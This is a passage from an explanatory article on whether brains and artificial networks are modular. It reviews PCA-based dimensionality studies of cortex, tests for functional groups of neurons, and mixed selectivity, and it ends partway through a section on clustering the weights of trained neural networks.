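Here v is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, m is the average covariance between neurons and s is the standard deviation of those covariances, each divided by the average variance. In population 1 the neurons have unequal variances but no covariance, so v = 0.6 and m = 0. In population 2 they have equal variances but vary together, so v = 0 and m = 0.6. Each population has only one pair of neurons, so s = 0, and D = 2/1.36 in both populations.

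In population 1, silencing neuron 1 is the same operation as removing the first component. It removes *a* and leaves *b* intact. Population 2 uses the sum-and-difference code from the earlier example of colour and shape, so silencing neuron 1 damages both signals, while removing the first component still removes only *a*. After the silencing, a linear readout refitted to the remaining neuron would recover 80 per cent of the variance of *a* and 20 per cent of the variance of *b*.

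Even the loadings can't distinguish the two populations if the signals have equal variances. If *b* also had a variance of 4, both covariance matrices would have 4s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Every direction would then be an eigenvector, and sampling noise would determine which perpendicular pair PCA returned. Population 1 might get mixed loadings, while population 2 might get one neuron per component.

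Correlated signals cause a similar problem. Suppose *a* and *b* keep variances of 4 and 1 but have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the experimenter chose stimuli in which the two tend to rise together. The first component of population 1 then has loadings of 0.96 and 0.29, although each neuron still carries one signal.

Each neuron's loadings on the leading components give it a position. A recording of several hundred neurons has too many loadings to judge by eye, so researchers use statistical tests such as PAIRS to check whether the positions form groups.

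### How many dimensions cortical activity has

In tightly controlled experiments, a few components usually account for most of the variance. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) collects examples from several systems, including the olfactory systems of insects and the visual, prefrontal and motor cortex of mammals. In every example, the number of components needed was much smaller than the number of recorded neurons.

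One possible reason for low dimensionality is redundancy. In primary motor cortex, tens of millions of neurons control at most hundreds of muscles, as *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* points out, so many of those neurons must vary together. Gao and Ganguli argue that the task often limits dimensionality. When a monkey reaches in different directions, the averaged behaviour varies in only two ways, the direction of the reach and the time since it began, and neural activity changes smoothly with both. If activity stays similar over 60 degrees of direction and 100 milliseconds of time, a 600-millisecond reach can contain only about 6 × 6 = 36 distinct patterns across all directions, however many neurons researchers record. Gao and Ganguli's measure, neuronal task complexity, turns this rough count into a mathematical upper bound on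 dimensionality. Recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions supported their explanation.

They also proved that a small sample of neurons can be enough to recover the shape of the activity. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity, provided that the activity is randomly oriented relative to the axes of single neurons. This condition requires signals to be spread over many cells. If only 20 neurons in a million carried a signal, a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it. A low-dimensional result from a small sample is therefore poor evidence against small specialised groups.

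If tasks restrict population activity, that activity should have more dimensions when the animal has no task. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found this in the taste cortex of alert rats. Dimensionality grew with the number of neurons analyzed, and grew faster between trials than during responses to a stimulus.

Varied stimuli should also reveal more dimensions. *The fractal brain* describes an experiment in which Stringer and colleagues flashed natural images while recording more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The variance of the stimulus-related components followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, which means that the nth component had roughly 1/n of the variance of the first. In an ideal 1/n spectrum with 10,000 components, the first ten contain 30 per cent of the variance, the first hundred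 contain 53 per cent, and the participation ratio is about 58. One could call such activity low-dimensional because the participation ratio is far below 10,000, but nearly half the variance lies beyond the hundredth component, so one could also call it high-dimensional.

The review interprets the power law as a compromise between spreading variance more evenly, which makes the code less redundant, and concentrating it in fewer components, which makes the code more robust. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports an exponent near 1 in the primary visual cortex of macaques, though from only 166 neurons. Both analyses used cross-validated PCA, which finds components in the responses to one showing of the images and counts only the variance that recurs when the images are shown again. Random noise does not recur, so it cannot produce the long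 tail. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, from 2025, extends the finding to people.

In 2024 Manley and colleagues imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. About half the variance in activity lay in sixteen dimensions related to behaviour, but dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons recorded. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90 per cent of the dimensions were unrelated to the animals' spontaneous movements or sensory input, and they extended across the cortex without clustering in any region. The researchers do not know what this activity is for.

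Wang and colleagues found the opposite in larval zebrafish. In each fish, they recorded about 2,000 small patches of tissue, each probably containing several neurons, and the participation ratio levelled off as they included more patches. In their exchange with the journal's reviewers, they attribute the difference to the choice of method. Manley's group relied mainly on shared variance component analysis, which splits the neurons into two sets and finds patterns that vary together in both. When the group applied PCA to its own data, dimensionality levelled off too.

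The number of reliable components can be much larger than the participation ratio, which weights each component by its variance. If ten reliable components have a variance of 10 each and a thousand have a variance of 0.01 each, the count is 1,010 but the participation ratio is only about 12. Manley's result shows that the small components contain reliable signals, but not that any one of them accounts for much of the activity.

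Dahmen and colleagues studied the levelling-off in mouse visual cortex, using 26 sessions with 125 to 520 neurons each. The mice were free to run or rest on a treadmill in front of a grey screen. The formula above implies that D approaches 1/(m² + s²) as N grows, so even weak correlations eventually limit it. If v and m are 0 and s is 0.05, the participation ratio is 172 for 300 neurons, only 385 for 10,000, and never more than 400. The ratio estimated from the recordings levelled off by a few thousand neurons, at a value at least in the hundreds. The team tested its extrapolation on recordings of up to 10,000 neurons from the frontal cortex, and the predictions agreed well with the measured values.

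The main cause of the limit was s, the spread of many weak positive and negative correlations. Dahmen and colleagues attribute this spread to strong recurrent connections, and derive

D/N = (1 − R²)²

where R measures the strength of recurrence and activity becomes unstable at R = 1. They estimated that R was above 0.8 in 93 per cent of the activity states they identified. At R = 0.8, D is about 13 per cent of the number of neurons. A network can therefore have few dimensions relative to its size simply because its neurons influence one another strongly, with no modules at all.

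The way dimensionality grows with sample size may still provide some evidence about wiring. Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, compared simulated networks with and without clusters of connected neurons. Dimensionality grew differently in the two kinds of network, and recordings from visual cortex matched the clustered network better. This is indirect support for structural modularity, since other kinds of wiring might produce the same growth.

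Researchers can make the same measurements in artificial networks. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* relates the participation ratio of trained vision networks to how well their activity predicts responses in the brain. Networks whose activity had more dimensions tended to predict these responses better. This trend was clearest in high-level visual areas of monkeys and people, but did not hold in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. However, as populations 1 and 2 show, a similar number of dimensions does not imply a similar division of labour.

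### Separate subspaces for preparing and moving

PCA reveals more about modularity when researchers apply it to two computations separately and compare the resulting subspaces. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, did this with two monkeys that waited for a signal before reaching to one of eight targets. The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one animal and 98 in the other, and ran PCA separately on 300 milliseconds of activity during preparation and 300 milliseconds around the movement.

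They then measured the overlap with an alignment index, which divides the variance of the preparatory activity along the top ten movement components by its variance along its own top ten components. The index is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it was close to 0 in both monkeys. Two randomly chosen subspaces of a high-dimensional space may be nearly perpendicular by chance, so the researchers also drew random sets of dimensions that matched the overall covariance of the recordings. The real subspaces overlapped even less than the random ones.

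Most neurons were active during both preparation and movement, and a statistical test found no sign of a preparation-only group and a movement-only group, so separate groups of neurons did not produce this result. Instead, the correlations between neurons changed. How similarly two cells responded during preparation barely predicted how similarly they responded a few hundred milliseconds later (R² was 0.11 in one monkey and 0.09 in the other). Two preparatory dimensions captured about 70 per cent of the variance during preparation, four movement dimensions captured a similar share during movement, and most neurons contributed to both sets of dimensions.

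Motor cortex therefore resembles population 2 more than population 1, because the same cells contribute to separate subspaces. But the subspaces are not independent. Activity in the preparatory subspace before the signal to move predicted activity in the movement subspace during the reach, with R² values of 0.95 and 0.97. Activity seems to pass from one to the other just before the movement begins. This is compatible with two modules in sequence, but recordings alone cannot confirm it. A direct test would disturb activity along the preparatory directions and check whether the reach changes as predicted.

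Elsayed and colleagues also ran the same analysis on four existing models of motor cortex, two of them recurrent neural networks. The models' units had responses similar to those of real neurons, but the subspaces overlapped in all four. Networks can evidently produce suitable muscle commands without the separation found in the monkeys. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* presents a later model that does reproduce the separation, by treating preparation as a way of steering activity to a good starting point for the movement. That study also found separate subspaces in recordings from two monkeys, with participation ratios of 5 to 8 in each period.

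### Patterns that PCA creates by itself

PCA uses only variances and covariances, so it cannot distinguish datasets that share them. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with three sets of points that have identical principal components: an oval cloud, several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. The outline is a single curved line, so one number is enough to locate any point on it, but PCA gives it two dimensions.

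Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023 that PCA of recordings over time can produce a subtler artefact, "phantom oscillations", which are wave-like components in data that contain no oscillation. The time courses of the components are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, a table that compares each moment with every other. If activity changes smoothly, nearby moments resemble each other and distant ones do not. When the resemblance also depends only on the gap between two moments, the eigenvectors are approximately sine waves, and the slowest waves account for the most variance. Plotting one wave against another gives neat curves that look like the path of a computation.

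Small differences in timing between neurons also create components. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) gives a simple derivation. Suppose every neuron carries the same signal z(t), with its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Then

xᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the signal's rate of change. There is only one signal, but PCA will find a second component that roughly follows z′. In recordings from a memory task, the second and third components related to the animal's decision looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and the preprint treats them as likely artefacts. Anyone who counted them as separate signals would have found modules in a difference of timing.

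Phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies account for more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) used this to check an artificial network trained on properties of atomic nuclei. The network represents each possible number of protons by a learned list of values, and the first two components of these lists separate even numbers from odd ones. An even-odd pattern has the highest possible frequency, whereas phantom oscillations caused by smoothness would have the lowest frequencies in the first components. The pattern also matches a physical difference, since nuclei with even and odd numbers of protons differ in stability.

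The same caution applies to motor cortex, where activity in the movement subspace appears to rotate. Dyer and Kording note that jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotations, can find them where none exist. The evidence for the separation between preparation and movement is stronger, because the separation does not depend on the shape of the paths and Elsayed and colleagues compared it with chance.

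### What labels add

Ordinary PCA does not use any information about what each condition was, so one component may mix the stimulus, the decision and the passage of time. Demixed PCA, which Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) presented in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, adds that information. The researcher first chooses the variables of interest and averages the activity over all the others, which gives a table X_φ for each variable φ. The method then finds a decoder D and an encoder F that minimise

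‖X_φ − XDF‖²

The decoder D computes a few component values from the full activity, and the encoder F uses them to reconstruct the part of the activity that depends on φ. Because D and F can differ, the method can ignore directions contaminated by other variables when extracting a signal and still describe accurately how the signal appears across the neurons. *Neuronal population representation of human emotional memory* contrasts this with linear discriminant analysis, which also uses labels and separates conditions well but distorts the geometry of the activity. PCA preserves that geometry but mixes the conditions.

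Labels solve the problem of equal variances in the two-neuron example. Let *a* and *b* both take the values 2 and −2. In population 1, averaging over *b* leaves activities of (2, 0) when *a* is 2 and (−2, 0) when it is −2, so *a* lies along neuron 1. In population 2, the averages are (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, −1.41), so *a* lies along the direction in which both neurons change equally. Demixed PCA can therefore distinguish the two populations, which PCA could not. Researchers who study artificial networks can similarly train a rotation that gives each task its own subspace.

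Demixed PCA relies on labels supplied by the experimenter, so it cannot discover a variable that the experimenter did not include. It also does not remove timing artefacts, since the suspicious derivatives in the memory task were themselves demixed components. Activity outside the direction that distinguishes two choices may also help to produce the choice. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025) examined mice that heard a tone, waited 1.2 seconds and licked to the left or right. The researchers used labelled trials to find one direction each for the tone, the choice and the response. In models trained on the recordings, activity outside these three directions helped to drive the decision, so an analysis that kept only those directions would have discarded part of the mechanism.

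## Whether cortical neurons fall into functional groups

In the motor cortex of monkeys, most cells take part in both preparing and executing movements, with no separate group for either. Neuroscientists disagree about how typical this is of the cortex. To compare the neurons in an area, they describe each by its response profile, a list of how strongly it responds in each condition of an experiment. If the area contains functional groups, the profiles form clusters, with few neurons in between. Otherwise the profiles spread continuously, and every intermediate profile occurs. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues call the clustered arrangement categorical and the continuous one category-free in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*.

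Neurons with mixed selectivity can still form groups. For example, an area might have one group of cells that all respond to loud sounds on the left and another that all respond to quiet sounds on the right. Each cell's response would depend on both loudness and location, but the cells would still fall into two clear groups.

### Testing for groups

In 2014 David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland introduced a test called PAIRS, short for projection angle index of response similarity. It has four steps:

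1. Average each neuron's activity in every condition, and use PCA to reduce these averages to a few numbers. Each neuron is then an arrow in a space of a few dimensions, and the arrow's direction shows what the neuron responds to.
2. Measure the angle between each neuron's arrow and all the others, and average the angles to its few nearest neighbours.
3. Draw the same number of arrows in random directions and measure their angles in the same way. Repeating this many times shows what to expect from a population without groups.
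4. Subtract the median angle for the real neurons from the median for the random arrows, and divide by the random median. A clearly positive result means that the neurons bunch together.

For twelve neurons with random directions in a plane, the median angle between a neuron and its nearest neighbour is about 11 degrees. If the neurons instead form three groups of four, with 2 degrees between neighbours inside each group, the median is 2 degrees, and the index based on only the nearest neighbour is (11 − 2)/11, or about 0.8.

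The random arrows in PAIRS point in all directions equally often, which can make a population without groups look clustered. Suppose the neurons' responses to movement vary four times as much as their responses to sound, and both follow independent bell curves. Half the arrows then lie within 14 degrees of the movement axis because the whole cloud is stretched, whereas equal spreading would put only 16 per cent there. A later version, ePAIRS ("e" for elliptical), draws its random arrows from a bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance as the data, so the comparison population is stretched by the same amount.

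A positive ePAIRS result rules out one kind of continuous spread, but it doesn't prove that neurons fall into separate groups. For example, most neurons might respond weakly to both movement and sound, while a few respond strongly to one or, more rarely, to both. Arrows would then be more common near the two axes than in a bell-shaped cloud, but there may be no gap between "movement neurons" and "sound neurons".

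### Opposite results in rats

Raposo and colleagues applied their test to the posterior parietal cortex of rats that judged whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. They found no groups. Preferences for a choice and for sight or hearing were scattered across the neurons as if at random. The population also used different dimensions when the rats were deciding than when they were moving, much as the monkeys' motor cortex does for preparing and moving.

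By contrast, in 2019 Junya Hirokawa and colleagues reported that neurons do form functional groups in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in judging value. Their rats chose a side according to the smell of a mixture, and the researchers varied how much reward each side offered. Each group's response profile matched one quantity in a model of the rats' choices, such as the rat's confidence in its decision. Neurons that send their output to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions, mainly carried a single quantity, the overall value. This makes it less likely that the groups are only a product of the clustering method, since the method did not use information about where the neurons send their output.

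The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a 2023 conference session at which those who argued that neurons are specialised cited the orbitofrontal result. Their opponents replied that researchers recording with a single electrode tend to notice selective cells and miss quieter neighbours that respond to many things.

Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, developed a different test. It groups the neurons twice, once by their responses alone and once by the variables they might encode, and measures how well the two groupings agree. They also concluded that the area's code is categorical.

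Some conclusions do not depend on whether cortical neurons fall into functional groups. A study of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex found that different layers carry different decision variables, but its analysis assumed that each neuron encodes just one. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis without this assumption and found that the difference between layers remained.

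### What mixed responses make possible

Sceptics of functional groups also argue on theoretical grounds that a brain with only specialised neurons would be less flexible. According to Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), highly specialised neurons give a low-dimensional code, from which a simple readout cannot produce many of the responses that depend on combinations of variables.

Suppose an animal hears two tones and should respond only if they differ. Let *a* be 1 if the first tone is high and 0 if it is low, and let *b* describe the second tone in the same way. The animal has to compute "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1. A linear readout multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the products and responds if the total exceeds a threshold, θ. If one neuron carries *a* and another carries *b*, the weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy four conditions:

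- both tones low: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first high: w₁ > θ
- only the second high: w₂ > θ
- both high: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work. A third neuron that carries *a* + *b* doesn't help, because the readout could already add the two signals.

A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity helps, because its response is not a sum of separate responses to each variable. If the third neuron's response is the product *ab*, it fires only when both tones are high, and the readout can compute *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is 1 if the tones differ and 0 if they match. Four conditions can be divided into "respond" and "do not respond" in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A linear readout can produce 14 of these with only the two specialised neurons, and all 16 once the third is added.

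The number of possible divisions doubles with every added condition, so the advantage can become very large. In 2013 Fusi's laboratory examined this advantage in 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember them and their order. In some blocks of trials they then had to recognise a matching sequence, and in others to look at the two objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

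Many neurons responded to specific combinations of test and objects. One neuron responded only in the recall test and only when object C came first, and then mainly to objects A and D as the second object. The researchers then altered the data so that no neuron's average activity differed between the two kinds of test. A decoder could still identify which test the monkey was doing from the neurons' responses to combinations.

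The researchers estimated dimensionality by counting how many divisions of the conditions a linear readout could produce. During the delay after the second object, the estimate reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, or 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) divisions. Simulated specialised neurons with the same amount of noise gave fewer than 8 dimensions, or fewer than 256 divisions. The maximum is partly an extrapolation, because reaching it required more neurons than the researchers had recorded, and they created the extra ones by relabelling the objects in the real neurons' responses.

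Dimensionality fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test. Differences in average firing rate, trial-to-trial variability or the number of trials did not account for the fall. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice navigating by two visual cues, where the rewarded direction depended on the XOR combination of the cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, near the midline at the back of the brain, each cell carried 86 per cent less information about this combination on error trials. The mice completed these trials with similar timing, so they had probably not just stopped paying attention. Both results link mixed responses to correct behaviour, but neither shows how removing only the mixing would affect behaviour.

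Mixing can also make a readout generalise less well. In an extreme code for the two tones, each of the four combinations has its own neuron, and a linear readout can produce all 16 divisions. But if the readout is trained to report the first tone using only trials in which the second was low, the weights of the two neurons that fire when the second tone is high don't change, so on those trials it is correct only by chance. With one specialised neuron per tone, the same training would have increased the weight of the neuron for the first tone, and the readout would have been correct whatever the second tone was.

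As a compromise, a population could keep the two specialised neurons and add a third that carries 0.1 × *ab*. A readout trained on the first tone will still generalise. It can also solve XOR, but only by giving the weak neuron a weight of −20, which also multiplies any noise in that neuron by 20. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre-frontal cortex* (2020) discusses evidence that real populations keep some of this regularity. Both areas represented task variables in an abstract format that supports generalisation to new situations.

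The XOR argument supports nonlinear mixing, which is different from a continuous spread of response profiles. If every neuron added *a* and *b* in its own random proportions, the profiles would spread continuously, but a linear readout still could not solve XOR. With a few groups of neurons, each with the right nonlinear response, it could. So the argument does not rule out functional groups, though it does suggest that having only a few kinds of neuron would limit what an animal could learn quickly.

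### A survey of the mouse cortex

The rat studies disagree, but they examined different areas and used different tasks. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared many areas in one task, using the International Brain Laboratory's recordings of mice that turned a wheel to centre a visual pattern. The data included 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions.

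For every neuron, the researchers fitted a model that predicted its activity from eight variables: the side and contrast of the pattern, the side that was currently more likely, the mouse's choice, the outcome, wheel movement, whisker movement and licking. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the neurons in each area into groups. They judged the groups by the silhouette score, which is high when a neuron is close to members of its own group and far from neurons outside it.

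Because k-means always returns groups, they compared this score with scores from artificial populations that had the same averages and covariances but no groups, an idea they took from ePAIRS. In the primary visual cortex, k-means found some groups that seemed to follow the more likely side and others that seemed to follow whisker movement. Several of these also appeared in the artificial data, but the real groups were more distinct than chance would predict.

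Only three areas passed the test: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that serves the upper limb. Clustering weakened from sensory areas towards cognitive ones (rank correlation of −0.63 with an area's position in the hierarchy). The groups reflected more than each area's own sense. In the auditory cortex, for example, reward and whisker movement contributed most to the clustering.

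Groups reappeared in some cases when the researchers pooled neurons from several areas that had no groups of their own. Neurons pooled from the somatomotor areas formed clusters, as did those from the areas along the midline, but those from the prefrontal and lateral areas did not. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the announcement by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute of the study's 2026 publication in *Nature*, Posani compares this to a map of voters in which whole districts lean one way but neighbours within a district hold a mixture of opinions.

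The researchers also worked out that if all the neurons in an area belong to *k* groups with identical members, the activity can have at most *k* dimensions, because each group behaves like a single large neuron. In their data, areas with stronger clustering did have lower participation ratios. However, a measure of how well a linear readout can separate the conditions was close to its maximum in every area, including the three with groups. Neurons within real groups evidently vary enough to avoid most of the loss that the theory predicts for groups with identical members.

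Fusi, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that specialised neurons exist but are "the exceptions". The evidence for this is good for the task studied but weaker for the cortex in general, because a single task cannot reveal groups specialised for abilities it does not use. The model also accounted for only 16 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activity on average. According to The Transmitter, Fusi and colleagues accept that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

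### One group for two kinds of memory

In August 2026, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* announced the first evidence of groups of neurons that the brain reuses to perform the same computation on different information. The evidence for reuse comes from two stages of a single task. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) describe the experiment in detail in an earlier version of the study, *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*.

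Mice heard a high or low tone, waited a second, heard another tone and waited another second. They then had to lick if the two tones matched and refrain if they didn't, which is a version of the XOR problem. The researchers balanced the combinations of tones, so the first tone alone did not predict the correct response. During the first wait a mouse had to remember the tone, while during the second it could remember whether to lick.

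The recordings covered 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex. A decoder trained to identify the first tone from prefrontal activity late in the first wait could also predict the mouse's choice late in the second wait, and a decoder trained on the choice could identify the tone. The memories of the tone and the choice therefore shared a direction of activity, and mice in which the directions for the two memories were more closely aligned performed better. The sharing was weaker in the parietal cortex. The shared memory direction did not appear when the mice listened to the tones without having to respond.

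ePAIRS rejected a random spread of profiles in both areas (p < 0.001). A further analysis, which models the population as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, divided the prefrontal neurons into four groups and the parietal neurons into three. One prefrontal group mainly distinguished the tones while they were playing. Another distinguished the tones during the first wait and the planned responses during the second, and it contributed strongly to the shared memory direction. If these groups are real, the prefrontal cortex has unit-level modularity as well as subspace-level modularity, at least in this task.

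The number of groups is less certain than their existence. Several overlapping bell-shaped distributions can approximate any irregular cloud of points, even one without gaps. But in most of the groups, neurons' activity also fluctuated together more than it did between neurons from different groups, which a purely arbitrary division would not explain.

Posani and colleagues found no groups in the prefrontal cortex, but the two results may be compatible. Mice in the wheel task did not have to remember a stimulus during a delay, so a group of neurons specialised for doing that was unlikely to be detected. The two studies also used different tests. ePAIRS can detect neurons that bunch along certain directions even when they do not form the compact clusters that raise a silhouette score.

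The causal evidence from mice so far concerns whole cortical areas. Silencing the prefrontal or parietal cortex with light made the mice less accurate at most stages of the task. Osako and colleagues silenced individual groups only in recurrent artificial networks that they had trained to reproduce the recorded activity. Silencing some groups in these networks disrupted the processing of the tones, while silencing others disrupted the memory. The researchers have not yet tested for this double dissociation in mice, but they plan to silence the groups there.

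Other work from Buschman's laboratory gives better evidence of reuse across separate tasks. Monkeys switched between three related tasks, and the same subspaces of neural activity carried information about the stimuli and movements in more than one task. This reuse involves shared directions of activity and does not require separate groups of cells.

### Syntax and meaning in single human neurons

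A similar dispute about language is whether part of the brain's language network responds more to syntax, the rules for combining words, than to word meaning. In 2020 Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues looked for such a part using fMRI. In one experiment people read sentences that contained either a grammatical error or a word that made no sense. In another they read pairs of sentences that differed only in their words or only in their structure, and in a third they judged whether such pairs meant the same thing. Both syntax and word meaning activated the whole network. No region responded more strongly to syntax, although some responded more strongly to word meaning. The researchers located the network separately in each person, so blurring between people cannot explain the result.

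Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026) studied single neurons in *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*. According to a news report by 季 (2026), *大脑如何构建句子* ("How the brain constructs sentences"), they recorded 579 neurons in the language areas of eight patients with electrodes in their brains to monitor epilepsy, while the patients spoke nearly 2,000 sentences in natural conversation. The researchers used language-processing software to analyse the syntax and meaning of each sentence, and looked for features that matched the neurons' activity.

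About 9.2 per cent of the neurons, or roughly 53, were tuned to parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Others tracked how words depended on one another or how deeply a word was nested in the sentence structure. Most tuned neurons followed either syntax or meaning, and very few followed both. Some of this activity began about a second before the patient said the word.

Both studies could be right, because their resolutions differ. Suppose a voxel contains 500,000 neurons and each has a 10 per cent chance of being a syntax neuron, independently of its neighbours. Each voxel would have about 50,000 syntax neurons, and the number would typically vary by only about 0.4 per cent from one voxel to the next. If meaning neurons were scattered in the same way, every voxel would respond to both syntax and meaning, even if no single neuron did.

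Two other findings fit this explanation. The MGRI Blog's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* describes the language neurons as broadly distributed, with the strongest responses in the left hemisphere. The local field potential, an electrical signal reflecting the combined activity of many cells near an electrode, carried different information from nearby single neurons.

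But resolution does not fully explain the difference. The patients were speaking, whereas the people in the scanner were reading, and planning a sentence may separate syntax from meaning more than understanding one does. Imaging studies also disagree with each other. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity* notes that some tightly controlled experiments found localised responses to syntax, while studies with natural language tended to find widely distributed ones.

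It is also unclear whether the overlap is smaller than chance would produce. If 9.2 per cent of neurons were tuned to parts of speech and another 9.2 per cent, chosen independently, were tuned to meaning, only about five of the 579 would be tuned to both. A stronger test would compare the observed overlap with this expected number and check whether the strengths of tuning to syntax and to meaning form separate clusters or a continuous spread. Counting only the neurons that pass a statistical threshold can make a continuous spread look like two types.

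In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) favour a single code, distributed over a population of neurons, that combines the different structures of language. Such a code could still include specialised cells, since many cells with narrow preferences can jointly represent a word in its context. In recordings from eight patients, the neurons together reflected up to five of the preceding words. The recordings cannot show whether syntax and meaning are separate computations, because researchers would have to disturb the cells tuned to one and see whether the other survived.

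## Groups in the connections of trained artificial networks

Neuroscientists have to estimate the brain's wiring from slices of tissue, scans or correlated activity, but the weights of an artificial network give its complete wiring. Researchers with a copy of the network can therefore search its weights for structural modules, using much the same graph methods as for brains. The best-known studies date from 2020 to 2022 and examined mostly small networks, many of them image classifiers. Comparable work on large language models is just beginning.

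### From weights to groups

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) represented trained networks as graphs. Each unit is a node, and the strength of the connection between two nodes is the absolute value of the weight between their units. Only units in neighbouring layers are connected. The graph leaves out the biases. It also treats a weight of −2 like a weight of 2, so it does not distinguish a unit that excites another from one that suppresses it.

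To score a division into k groups, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut, instead of Newman's Q:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the group / total weight attached to the group), summed over all groups

The total in the denominator counts a connection inside the group twice, as the sum for Q does. In the earlier graph of two triangles joined by one connection, each triangle has a total of 7 and one connection leaving it, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29. A lower n-cut means better separation, and moving *c* into the other group raises it to 2/4 + 2/10 = 0.7. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's weight that leaves the group, which is one seventh for the triangles. Putting all the nodes in one group gives an n-cut of 0, because no weight leaves, so researchers have to choose k in advance.

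Spectral clustering looks for a division with a low n-cut in three steps:

1. Form the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A contains the strength of every connection and D has each node's total on its diagonal.
2. Calculate the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per node, so every node now has k coordinates.
3. Group the nodes by their coordinates with k-means.

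For the triangles, every entry of the first eigenvector is the same, so it does not separate the nodes. The second can be scaled to have entries of 1, 1 and 0.59 for *a*, *b* and *c*, and −0.59, −1 and −1 for *d*, *e* and *f*. K-means then groups the nodes into the two triangles. The entries for *c* and *d* are closer to zero because these nodes are connected to each other.

### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

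Filan and colleagues' main experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The networks learned to classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The researchers then pruned some of them, gradually setting 90 per cent of the weights to zero. They divided each network into 12 groups. For comparison, they made 50 copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer, and clustered the copies in the same way. If a trained network has a lower n-cut than all its copies, its mixture of strong and weak weights cannot explain its groups.

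They also tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. A node in these networks is a channel, the set of units that share a filter. They trained VGG, a deeper convolutional design, on small colour photographs. For some of the conditions, the table gives averages over five networks.

| Network | Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all their copies |
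|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | No pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning and L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning and L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
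| VGG, photographs | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs | Pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Before training, the fully connected networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Pruning lowered the n-cut substantially, but it did the same for the shuffled copies, so most of the drop comes from having fewer connections. Dropout, which turns off randomly chosen units during training, widened the gap between the real networks and their shuffled copies.

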